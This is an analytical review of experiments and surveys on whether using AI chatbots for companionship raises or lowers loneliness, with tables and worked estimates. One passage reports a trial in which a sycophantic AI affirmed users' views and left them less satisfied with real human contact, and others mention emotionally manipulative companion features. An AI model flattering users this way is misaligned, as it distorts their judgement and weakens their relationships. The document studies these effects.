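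Dropout could also have biased the result. Participants could earn an $80 bonus in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group, and the final survey was completed by 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the one-day group. If dropouts were less lonely than those who stayed, the one-day group would look lonelier than it really was. For this to explain the whole effect, dropouts from both groups would need to have improved by nearly 0.9 standard deviations more than those who stayed. That is implausible, but a smaller difference would be enough if the two groups lost different kinds of people. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts.

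About a fifth of those in the 14-day group who finished the study used AI during the break. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because removing them would have undone the random assignment. The effect of a complete break is therefore probably somewhat larger in magnitude than −0.10. OpenAI helped fund participants' payments but had no role in the design or analysis.

### A stranger, a diary and a word game

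Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested companionship more directly. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted a first-year student they had not met. Another texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had set up to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC Psychology, students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15.

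404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer. It fell by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot Sam and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Because the chatbot did no better than the journal, its 2% should not count as a benefit of AI. UBC Psychology reports that only the peer group became less lonely, presumably because the other two changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

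These percentages are changes in the loneliness score, not in the number of lonely students. If the average score was 45 at the start, a 9% fall would be about four points and a 2% fall about one point.

Students in both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day, according to PsyPost, so the amount of texting does not explain why a peer helped more. Li attributes the difference to a chatbot giving people no chance to support someone else. A simpler possibility is that the peer was a potential friend. Two first-year students who have texted for a week can meet for lunch, and each may introduce the other to more people. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because a real student offers both a chance to give support and a possible friendship.

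The study has the advantage that the researchers recorded their plans in advance, according to the thesis version, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025). But with about 100 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect of the chatbot. The smallest difference that a simple two-group comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

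2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of people in each group. With 100 students per group, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.4 standard deviations, four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. Adjusting for students' initial loneliness improves the precision, but probably not enough to detect an effect of 0.1.

The same problem affects *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared Replika with word games. According to De Freitas's summary, 183 people used one or the other every day for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted social connection more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had a larger influence on their dealings with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming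 than Replika. These results are evidence against a large effect in either direction from three weeks with a companion app, but not against a small one.

### Relief after 15 minutes

In experiments over a much shorter period, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos did not reduce it.

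The researchers also varied how the chatbot behaved. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine, reports that a chatbot told to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and one that was helpful but not empathetic reduced it slightly. The largest reduction came after 15 minutes with a chatbot that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat. Since the useless chatbot had no effect, taking part in a study or typing to a machine is probably not enough to make people feel less lonely. The results support the researchers' view that people feel less lonely when they feel heard.

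In another study, participants talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week and again reported feeling less lonely. Such relief can recur without changing how lonely someone usually is. For example, a man might rate his loneliness at 50 out of 100 each evening before talking to the chatbot and at 43 afterward. If a researcher asked him after a month how lonely he had felt lately, his answer might show no improvement, even though he felt better after each conversation.

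### Comparing one chatbot with another

Several longer trials gave every participant in the main comparison a chatbot, so they can show which kind of chatbot is better for people but not whether using one is better than using none.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness fell very slightly overall (a coefficient of −0.02), but in another study, students in British Columbia who kept a journal and used no chatbot also became slightly less lonely. The voice versions at first appeared to reduce loneliness more than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

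People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. This is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely participants may have talked for longer, so the finding, like Gallup's, doesn't show whether chatbot use causes loneliness.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how much the AI behaved like a friend. They adjusted a language model's internal calculations to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm, personal and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

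The warmer versions made people feel better straight after a conversation, but this advantage faded over the month. At the end, people with warm and cold versions differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10) on a combined score for loneliness and social connection. Warmth is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on loneliness over four weeks, at least for the average adult. Yet people with warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future, which suggests that wanting to return to a chatbot is not good evidence that it is relieving loneliness.

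Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested Turkle's concern that chatbots change what people expect from friends. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, and others with one that stayed neutral. A third group was given a more challenging AI, and a fourth was given none.

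People with the affirming AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. They also felt nearly as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives (a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group). This matches the mechanism Turkle describes, because people's judgement of their relationships changed while their social habits did not. However, the effect was small, and satisfaction with social contact is not the same as loneliness.

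### A month of personal conversations

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* reports the largest experiment, which found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) instructed half of a large sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, such as ChatGPT. The other half carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, reduced life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone.

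Osmonbekov reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI rated the conversations as pleasant. They also spent less time in person with friends and family. People can therefore enjoy talking to AI while becoming lonelier. Osmonbekov also suggests that the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but the trial had no group that talked to a human instead.

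*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan for the trial, set out rival predictions about whether the conversations would bring relief or make people dwell on their problems, and whether people would see others more often or less often. The results favour the pessimistic prediction in both cases. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Fortune that a conversation with AI may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination".

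The effect could still be very small. The abstract does not give its size, and an experiment this large can detect changes that few people would notice. The researchers expected about 4,000 people in each group to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was 10 points on the full UCLA scale, that would be 0.6 points.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. The instructions told people to talk about their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns every day for four weeks, and focusing on one's worries that often might be discouraging even without AI. A comparison group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have helped to isolate the effect of AI. The students in British Columbia did not become lonelier from journaling, but they wrote only one sentence a day, which is much less demanding. The increase in dinners alone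 is harder to explain by rumination and fits better with AI taking the place of company.

People in the trial did not choose to start these conversations, unlike most people who use AI for companionship. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, show why this could matter. In two of their experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, so only some got their choice. After five minutes of conversation, participants rated AI support as better than human support only if they had originally chosen AI.

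The French result may therefore be too pessimistic for people who like talking to AI. But in the same experiments, talking to AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally wanted a person. Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI of 981 people, evidently the same trial that Fang describes. Personal conversations shifted people's preferences away from humans and towards AI, while other conversations did not. Someone who first talks to ChatGPT because her friends are asleep might later prefer it even when she could talk to them.

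### Why the results differ

The table covers the experiments that measured loneliness. "SD" stands for standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | Length | What people did | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Several samples | 15 minutes, or daily for a week | Talked to an AI companion | A person, YouTube videos or other chatbots | Fell about as much as with a person |
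| UBC Psychology | 296 students | 2 weeks | Texted a supportive chatbot | A peer or a journal | Fell about 2%, as with a journal; 9% with a peer |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people | 3 weeks | Talked to Replika | Word games | No overall effect |
| Fang | 981 people | 4 weeks | Talked to a chatbot by text or voice | Other versions and topics | Slight fall overall, with no group without a chatbot |
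| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Talked to a warm AI | A cold AI | No clear effect on a combined social score |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | Had daily personal conversations with AI | Usual behaviour | Rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | Gave up AI for 14 days | Gave up AI for one day | Fell by 0.10 SD more |

Much of the disagreement comes from when the studies asked about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt around the time of a conversation, while most of the others asked about loneliness after weeks of use. Kirk and colleagues found that people's moods improved after talking to a warmer AI, but the same people showed no clear social benefit after a month.

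The results also depend on what the AI is compared with. An AI companion can be better than watching videos and worse than texting another student. In De Freitas's experiments, 15 minutes with a chatbot helped as much as 15 minutes with a person, but over two weeks in British Columbia, the person helped more. Two weeks of contact can lead to a friendship, which is unlikely after one brief conversation with a stranger.

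"Better than nothing" can still mean harm in ordinary life, because people don't always use AI when they would otherwise have done nothing. Suppose that talking to AI lowers a woman's loneliness by one point compared with scrolling, and seeing a friend lowers it by four. Each conversation that replaces scrolling makes her one point less lonely, but each one that replaces the friend leaves her three points lonelier than she would have been. If s is the share of conversations that replace the friend, the average benefit is:

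(1 − s) × 1 − s × 3 = 1 − 4s

She benefits overall if fewer than a quarter of her chatbot conversations replace time with the friend, and is worse off if more than a quarter do. The same chatbot could therefore help someone who is alone most evenings and harm someone who would otherwise spend them with friends.

This could explain why the YouTube comparison and the French trial had different results. De Freitas and colleagues assigned the alternative activity, so the chatbot could not replace time with a friend during those 15 minutes. Fréget and colleagues compared AI conversations with whatever people normally did, which included dinner with others. Zhao and colleagues' participants also had their usual social lives, and they saw more people when AI was unavailable.

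General assistants and companion apps may displace different kinds of human contact. ChatGPT can replace asking other people for practical help, while a Replika character mostly takes up leisure time, some of which people would have spent alone. This might explain why a break from ChatGPT reduced loneliness while three weeks with Replika had no overall effect, but the Replika trial was too small to support a firm comparison.

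Pooling small trials has not settled the question either. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials, with 95 people in the AI groups and 95 in the comparison groups. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23. The trials' results differed so much that their average means very little.

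### The lack of experiments on minors

None of these experiments set out to study people under 18, though three of the eight ages in Gallup's survey are 15, 16 and 17. Kirk and colleagues and Fréget and colleagues studied only adults, and Zhao and colleagues recruited through Prolific, which does not accept minors. Participants in the British Columbia study were the closest in age to Gallup's respondents. Some Canadians start university at 17, so the study may have included some minors, but too few to analyze separately. Fréget and colleagues planned a separate analysis of people aged 18 to 24, an age group that overlaps with the older half of Gallup's respondents.

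Researchers have run trials of chatbots with adolescents, but mostly for purposes other than companionship. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, concludes that chatbots can reduce distress and encourage healthy behaviour. Results for generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT and Replika, were more variable than those for chatbots that select from prepared replies. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a wider review, finds more randomised trials of chatbots for therapy than for companionship. Trials of a chatbot that takes a teenager through anxiety exercises and then ends the session are a poor guide to the effects of one that will talk about anything late into the night.

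Teenagers could also respond differently from the adults in these trials. A 16-year-old sees classmates five days a week whether or not she asks them for help, so using ChatGPT for homework may reduce her contact with people less than it would for an adult who works from home. But she may still be learning how to make up after an argument, so a month of confiding in an AI instead of people could affect her more than it would an adult. An ethics committee would hesitate to assign her to use a companion app for a month, but would probably find a two-week break from one easier to approve.

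## Which young people and which kinds of use

Gallup's odds ratio of 1.7 is an average across users as different as a boy who once joked with ChatGPT and a girl who confides in a Replika character every night, in countries as different as Kenya and Japan. The link with loneliness could be much stronger for some young people than for others.

### Young people with online-only friends

Gault reported that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. One possible reason is that they are used to finding company by typing, so a chatbot is a smaller step for them than for those who see their friends in person. They may also spend more time online and come across more AI products. Or they may know nobody nearby who shares their interests, and look for company wherever they can find it.

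Online-only friendship could explain part of the link between AI companionship and loneliness, because young people who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends were lonelier, but that part is probably small. Suppose half of the 37% with an online-only friend use AI for companionship, compared with 23% of everyone else, which gives Gallup's overall figure of 33%. If 33% of those with an online-only friend and 25% of the rest are highly lonely, whether or not they use AI, the share who are highly lonely would be only about two percentage points higher among users than non-users. The odds ratio of 1.7 implies a gap of around 11 points.

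Very few young people can have given up in-person friends entirely, because only 4% had close digital friendships and no in-person friend. Even if all of them used AI for companionship, they would make up about one in eight of the young people who use it that way. Partial replacement is more plausible, though the survey's friendship questions would not detect it.

Век reports that 68% of young people with close online friends wanted more time with friends in real life. Gallup could compare how common this wish is among young people who do and don't use AI for companionship. If it is equally common, that would suggest users turn to AI when friends are unavailable. If it is less common among users, AI might be satisfying their need for company, or it might appeal to people who never wanted much company.

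Antipov writes that specialists have found no convincing evidence that friendship with AI by itself destroys real relationships. In the French trial, daily conversations with AI led adults to eat more dinners alone, which suggests that AI can reduce time with people. But eating alone more often does not necessarily mean losing friends.

### Ratings in Australia and Poland

Almost half of Australian users rated their AI companionship highly, compared with 12% of Polish users. The two countries may have different kinds of users. If Australians mostly try AI companionship because they like the idea, and Poles mostly because nobody else is available, their ratings will differ even with identical software. Chatbots may also be better company in English than in Polish. Or Poles may be more reluctant to choose the top of a scale, and so give the same experience a lower rating.

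Gallup could test the last explanation by comparing how people in each country rated their in-person friends. If Poles rated those friends low too, the difference would have more to do with how they answer questions than with AI.

Comparing the ratings of chatbots and friends directly is riskier, as the researchers warned. Across countries, 41% gave their in-person friendship a high rating, which is lower than the Australian figure for AI. This does not show that chatbots are better friends than people, because nearly every respondent had an in-person friend to rate, while only those who had chosen to use AI for companionship rated it. Anyone who disliked the idea had probably never tried it.

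High ratings are also weak evidence about loneliness. The loneliest person in a class might value a chatbot most. A country where users rate AI highly could therefore have a large loneliness gap between users and non-users, a small one, or none.

### Three ways to identify companionship

Gallup's yes-or-no question combines kinds of use that *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured separately. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. About 42% were aged 18 to 25. The same group's year-long study also recruited Character.AI users through Prolific, so some people may have taken part in both.

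The researchers first asked participants whether their main reason for using chatbots was productivity, entertainment, curiosity or companionship. Only 11.8% chose companionship. Participants then described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words, and 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", including nearly half of those who had chosen a main reason other than companionship.

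The third measure came from chat records. For a $20 bonus, 237 participants shared 4,664 conversations containing 464,687 messages. A language model summarised each conversation, and a second model used the summary to classify whether the conversation involved companionship. Three people who checked these classifications agreed with them 93% of the time, on average. Each participant's score was the share of conversations that involved companionship.

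The researchers adjusted for differences between people who shared records and people who did not. But participants chose which conversations to share, and no adjustment can show what was in the ones they kept private.

It is also hard to tell from the records whether users want company or fiction. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of the conversations, according to the paper. Someone writing a vampire romance with a chatbot may want an affectionate companion or just a good story.

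Two of the paper's figures cannot both be right. It reports that 92.9% of everyone who shared records had at least one companionship conversation, but that the share was 47.8% among those whose main use was something else. Only about 133 participants in the whole study named companionship as their main use, so even if all of them had shared records, the overall share could not have exceeded 77%. The main results do not depend on either figure, because they use the share of conversations.

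### Companionship and wellbeing

The outcome was overall wellbeing, not loneliness alone, and was measured with six questions, as in the group's year-long study. The questions covered loneliness, life satisfaction, pleasant and unpleasant feelings, support and belonging.

People who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing (coefficient 0.27). The intensity measure included time spent, the number of chatbots used, and questions about emotional connection and daily routine, so it partly reflects how much people liked using chatbots. The link between intensity and wellbeing disappeared in the analysis of chat records.

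Among people who used chatbots equally intensively, those whose main reason was companionship had lower wellbeing (−0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The coefficient was −0.32 for people who described their chatbot as a companion and −0.27 for the measure based on chat records. The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but the size of the other numbers in the equations implies that wellbeing is in points on the questionnaire's own scale.

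The first two coefficients suggest that the link is not confined to the small group of committed users, the 11.8%. These users made up about 19% of participants who described a chatbot as a companion and about 4% of the rest. If only they had lower wellbeing, that difference of 15 percentage points, multiplied by −0.48, would produce a coefficient of about −0.07 for the larger group, but the actual coefficient was −0.32. People who came mainly for fun but thought of the chatbot as a friend therefore seem to have had lower wellbeing too.

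Gallup's survey also counted people who would not name companionship as their main use. If the same pattern holds among teenagers, the loneliness Gallup found is unlikely to come only from a few who depend on chatbots.

### People who confide the most

Zhang and colleagues also asked how comfortable participants were sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots. People who confided more had clearly lower wellbeing if they used chatbots mainly for companionship, but slightly higher wellbeing (0.08) if they used them mainly for other reasons. The difference between these two associations was −0.38, with an interval from −0.63 to −0.14.

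The table uses these coefficients to compare the estimated wellbeing of people who came mainly for companionship with that of other users. "Little" and "a lot" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| How much people confide in chatbots | Difference in wellbeing from other users |
|---|---|
| Little | +0.10 |
| Average | −0.28 |
| A lot | −0.66 |

The estimate for people who confide little is too close to zero to count as a benefit. The pattern also depends on how the researchers identified companionship. When they used participants' own descriptions of the relationship, the corresponding difference was only −0.11 and not statistically significant. The −0.38 comes from a comparison with about 133 people, so it needs repeating with a larger group.

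The link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among intensive users when companionship was measured by main reason for use, but not when it was measured by participants' descriptions or chat records.

In friendships between people, confiding usually goes with higher wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots differ because they cannot share anything of their own in return and may respond badly to someone in distress. It may also be that people who are already distressed have more to confide, and would have lower wellbeing even if they had never opened the app. Where people disclosed the most, 60.8% of the conversations involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

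The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell these explanations apart, because they measured chatbot use and wellbeing at the same time. The chat records show what people talked about, but not how they would have felt without the conversations. Everyone in the study used Character.AI, so there was no group of non-users like the one in Gallup's survey.

### People with few human ties

The researchers measured human ties by asking participants how many relatives and how many friends they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. People with fewer ties were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, but the difference was small. Based on the coefficient of −0.03, about 15% of people one standard deviation below the average number of ties would use them this way, compared with 9% of those one standard deviation above it. People with fewer ties also confided more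 in chatbots.

Some results don't fit the idea that isolated people seek out AI companions. Single participants were slightly less likely than those with partners to give companionship as their main reason for use. The number of social ties people had was also unrelated to the share of companionship in their chat records.

Human ties were much more strongly linked to wellbeing than anything to do with chatbots, with coefficients of about 0.5 in the survey data. The researchers then tested whether chatbot companionship was linked to worse wellbeing among people with few ties than among people with many, and found no such difference (estimate 0.07, interval −0.14 to 0.28). In a further test, the data were about 6.5 times as likely if there was no difference as under the alternative the researchers specified. Companionship also did not appear to make up for a lack of human ties.

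Stanford HAI instead says that intense chatbot use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, but the paper's coefficients imply the opposite. The next table shows wellbeing relative to someone with average use and an average number of social ties. Low and high again mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| | Light chatbot use | Intense chatbot use | Difference |
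|---|---|---|---|
| Few human ties | −0.87 | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| Many human ties | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

People with few human ties had lower wellbeing than people with many, whatever their chatbot use. But the link between intense use and higher wellbeing was strongest among those with few ties. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that, in the same data, human ties made less difference to wellbeing among intensive users, and they suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. It is just as possible that chatbots help isolated people most, or that isolated people who feel well have more energy for a hobby like Character.AI.

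### The argument that isolated people bear more of the risk

In September 2026, Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University and two colleagues argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that AI companions could deepen social inequality. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) summarises their paper, which organises existing research into a framework and contains no new measurements.

One proposed pattern is that the rich get richer, with students who already have close friends benefiting more from chatbots than isolated students do. A student with close friends might rehearse an apology with a chatbot and then make it in person, which helps a real friendship. An isolated student might talk to the chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. That student gets less and less practice with people and may gradually lose social skills, which Zhang Qiyang and colleagues call "social deskilling".

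Research on the early internet found something similar. Robert Kraut, a psychologist who also worked on the Character.AI study, reported in 2002 that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. SmarterArticles points out that a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was at least talking to other people, so the effect could be larger for someone who withdraws into conversations with an AI companion.

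The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. Isolated people may use AI for companionship more, and the same amount of use may harm them more. Even if only the first is true, they would bear more of any harm per person. In the Character.AI study, the rates of companionship use were 15% for people with few ties and 9% for people with many. If each user were harmed equally, people with few ties would suffer about 1.7 times as much harm per person.

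The Character.AI results partly support the first claim but not the second. Hu's study of Chinese students is more favourable to the second, because support from AI predicted less loneliness only among students who also had good support from people. But this is evidence that isolated students benefit less, not that they are harmed more.

Any benefits might also be concentrated among isolated people. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom reported loneliness. Thirty said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them thinking about suicide. Their accounts cannot establish what would have happened without it, but if even some are right, keeping isolated people away from AI companions could do serious harm.

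Zhang Qiyang and colleagues recommend safeguards instead, including age-appropriate design, limits on emotionally manipulative features and compulsory crisis-response procedures. These could be worthwhile even if isolated users are no more vulnerable than others, because a 16-year-old with many friends can also tell a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself.

### Feeling like a burden

How many friends someone has may matter less than whether they feel able to ask those friends for help. A girl with four close friends might think she has already talked to them too much about her breakup and tell ChatGPT instead. Under the inequality argument, she would count as someone who has people to turn to.

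A report from August 2026 reportedly found that feeling like a burden predicted dependent AI use, while loneliness barely did. Its publisher, sample and measures are unknown, so it cannot count as evidence against the inequality argument. A survey could easily test the idea by asking young people both how many friends they could confide in and how often they hold back because they don't want to bother them.

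Such a result would not contradict Gallup's, because depending on AI is different from having used it for companionship, and loneliness could predict one but not the other.

### How other surveys define a companion

In the Character.AI study, the share of participants reporting companionship was 11.8% or 51.0%, depending on which of two ways the same people were asked about it. Differences between surveys are even harder to interpret because the people surveyed also differ.

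Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts the share of American adult internet users who use AI companions at 27%. The survey's own report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), lists entertainment, advice on personal matters, talking about feelings and company when lonely among their uses. This is broader than Gallup's definition. A man who asks a chatbot whether to forgive his brother could count as a companion user in Elon's survey, but Gallup would probably count him only under advice.

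Elon's figure was lower than Gallup's 33%, even though Elon used a broader definition. One likely reason is that Elon surveyed adults of all ages. If Gallup had combined companionship with every kind of advice, its figure would have been at least 68%.

Companionship and practical help also seem to overlap for these adults. Elon University reports that 67% of companion users had used AI for health and lifestyle advice, 41% for financial advice and 30% for legal matters. Someone may ask about a rent dispute and then talk about being tired of living alone.

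Young Life's figure of more than a third, reported by Crossmap News, is closest to Gallup's, but it counts people who said they have an AI companion. Christian Today's headline, *Third of young people now turning to AI for friendship, research finds*, describes a change in behaviour that a single survey could not measure.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Had used AI for companionship | 33% |
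| Young Life | Adolescents and young adults in 11 countries | Said they have an AI companion | More than a third |
| Elon University | American adults who use the internet | Emotional or social uses, apparently including entertainment and personal advice | 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | American adults on Character.AI | Companionship was the main use | 11.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same people | Described a chatbot as a companion | 51.0% |

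The type of app affects the share too. In a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Many people could still use ChatGPT for companionship, because a person who does might send only one personal message in 50.

No comparable share for companionship was found in the Digital Wellness Lab's May 2026 survey of teenagers.

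Of the surveys in the table, only Gallup's is known to compare loneliness between users and non-users. Elon's survey lists company when lonely as a reason for using AI, but people who give that reason may be no lonelier overall than people who never use it. In Young Life's survey, most respondents with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives, but that could also be true of someone who isn't lonely. Neither result confirms Gallup's link or counts against it. To check it, Elon and Young Life would need to ask all respondents the same loneliness question, including those who have never talked to a chatbot.
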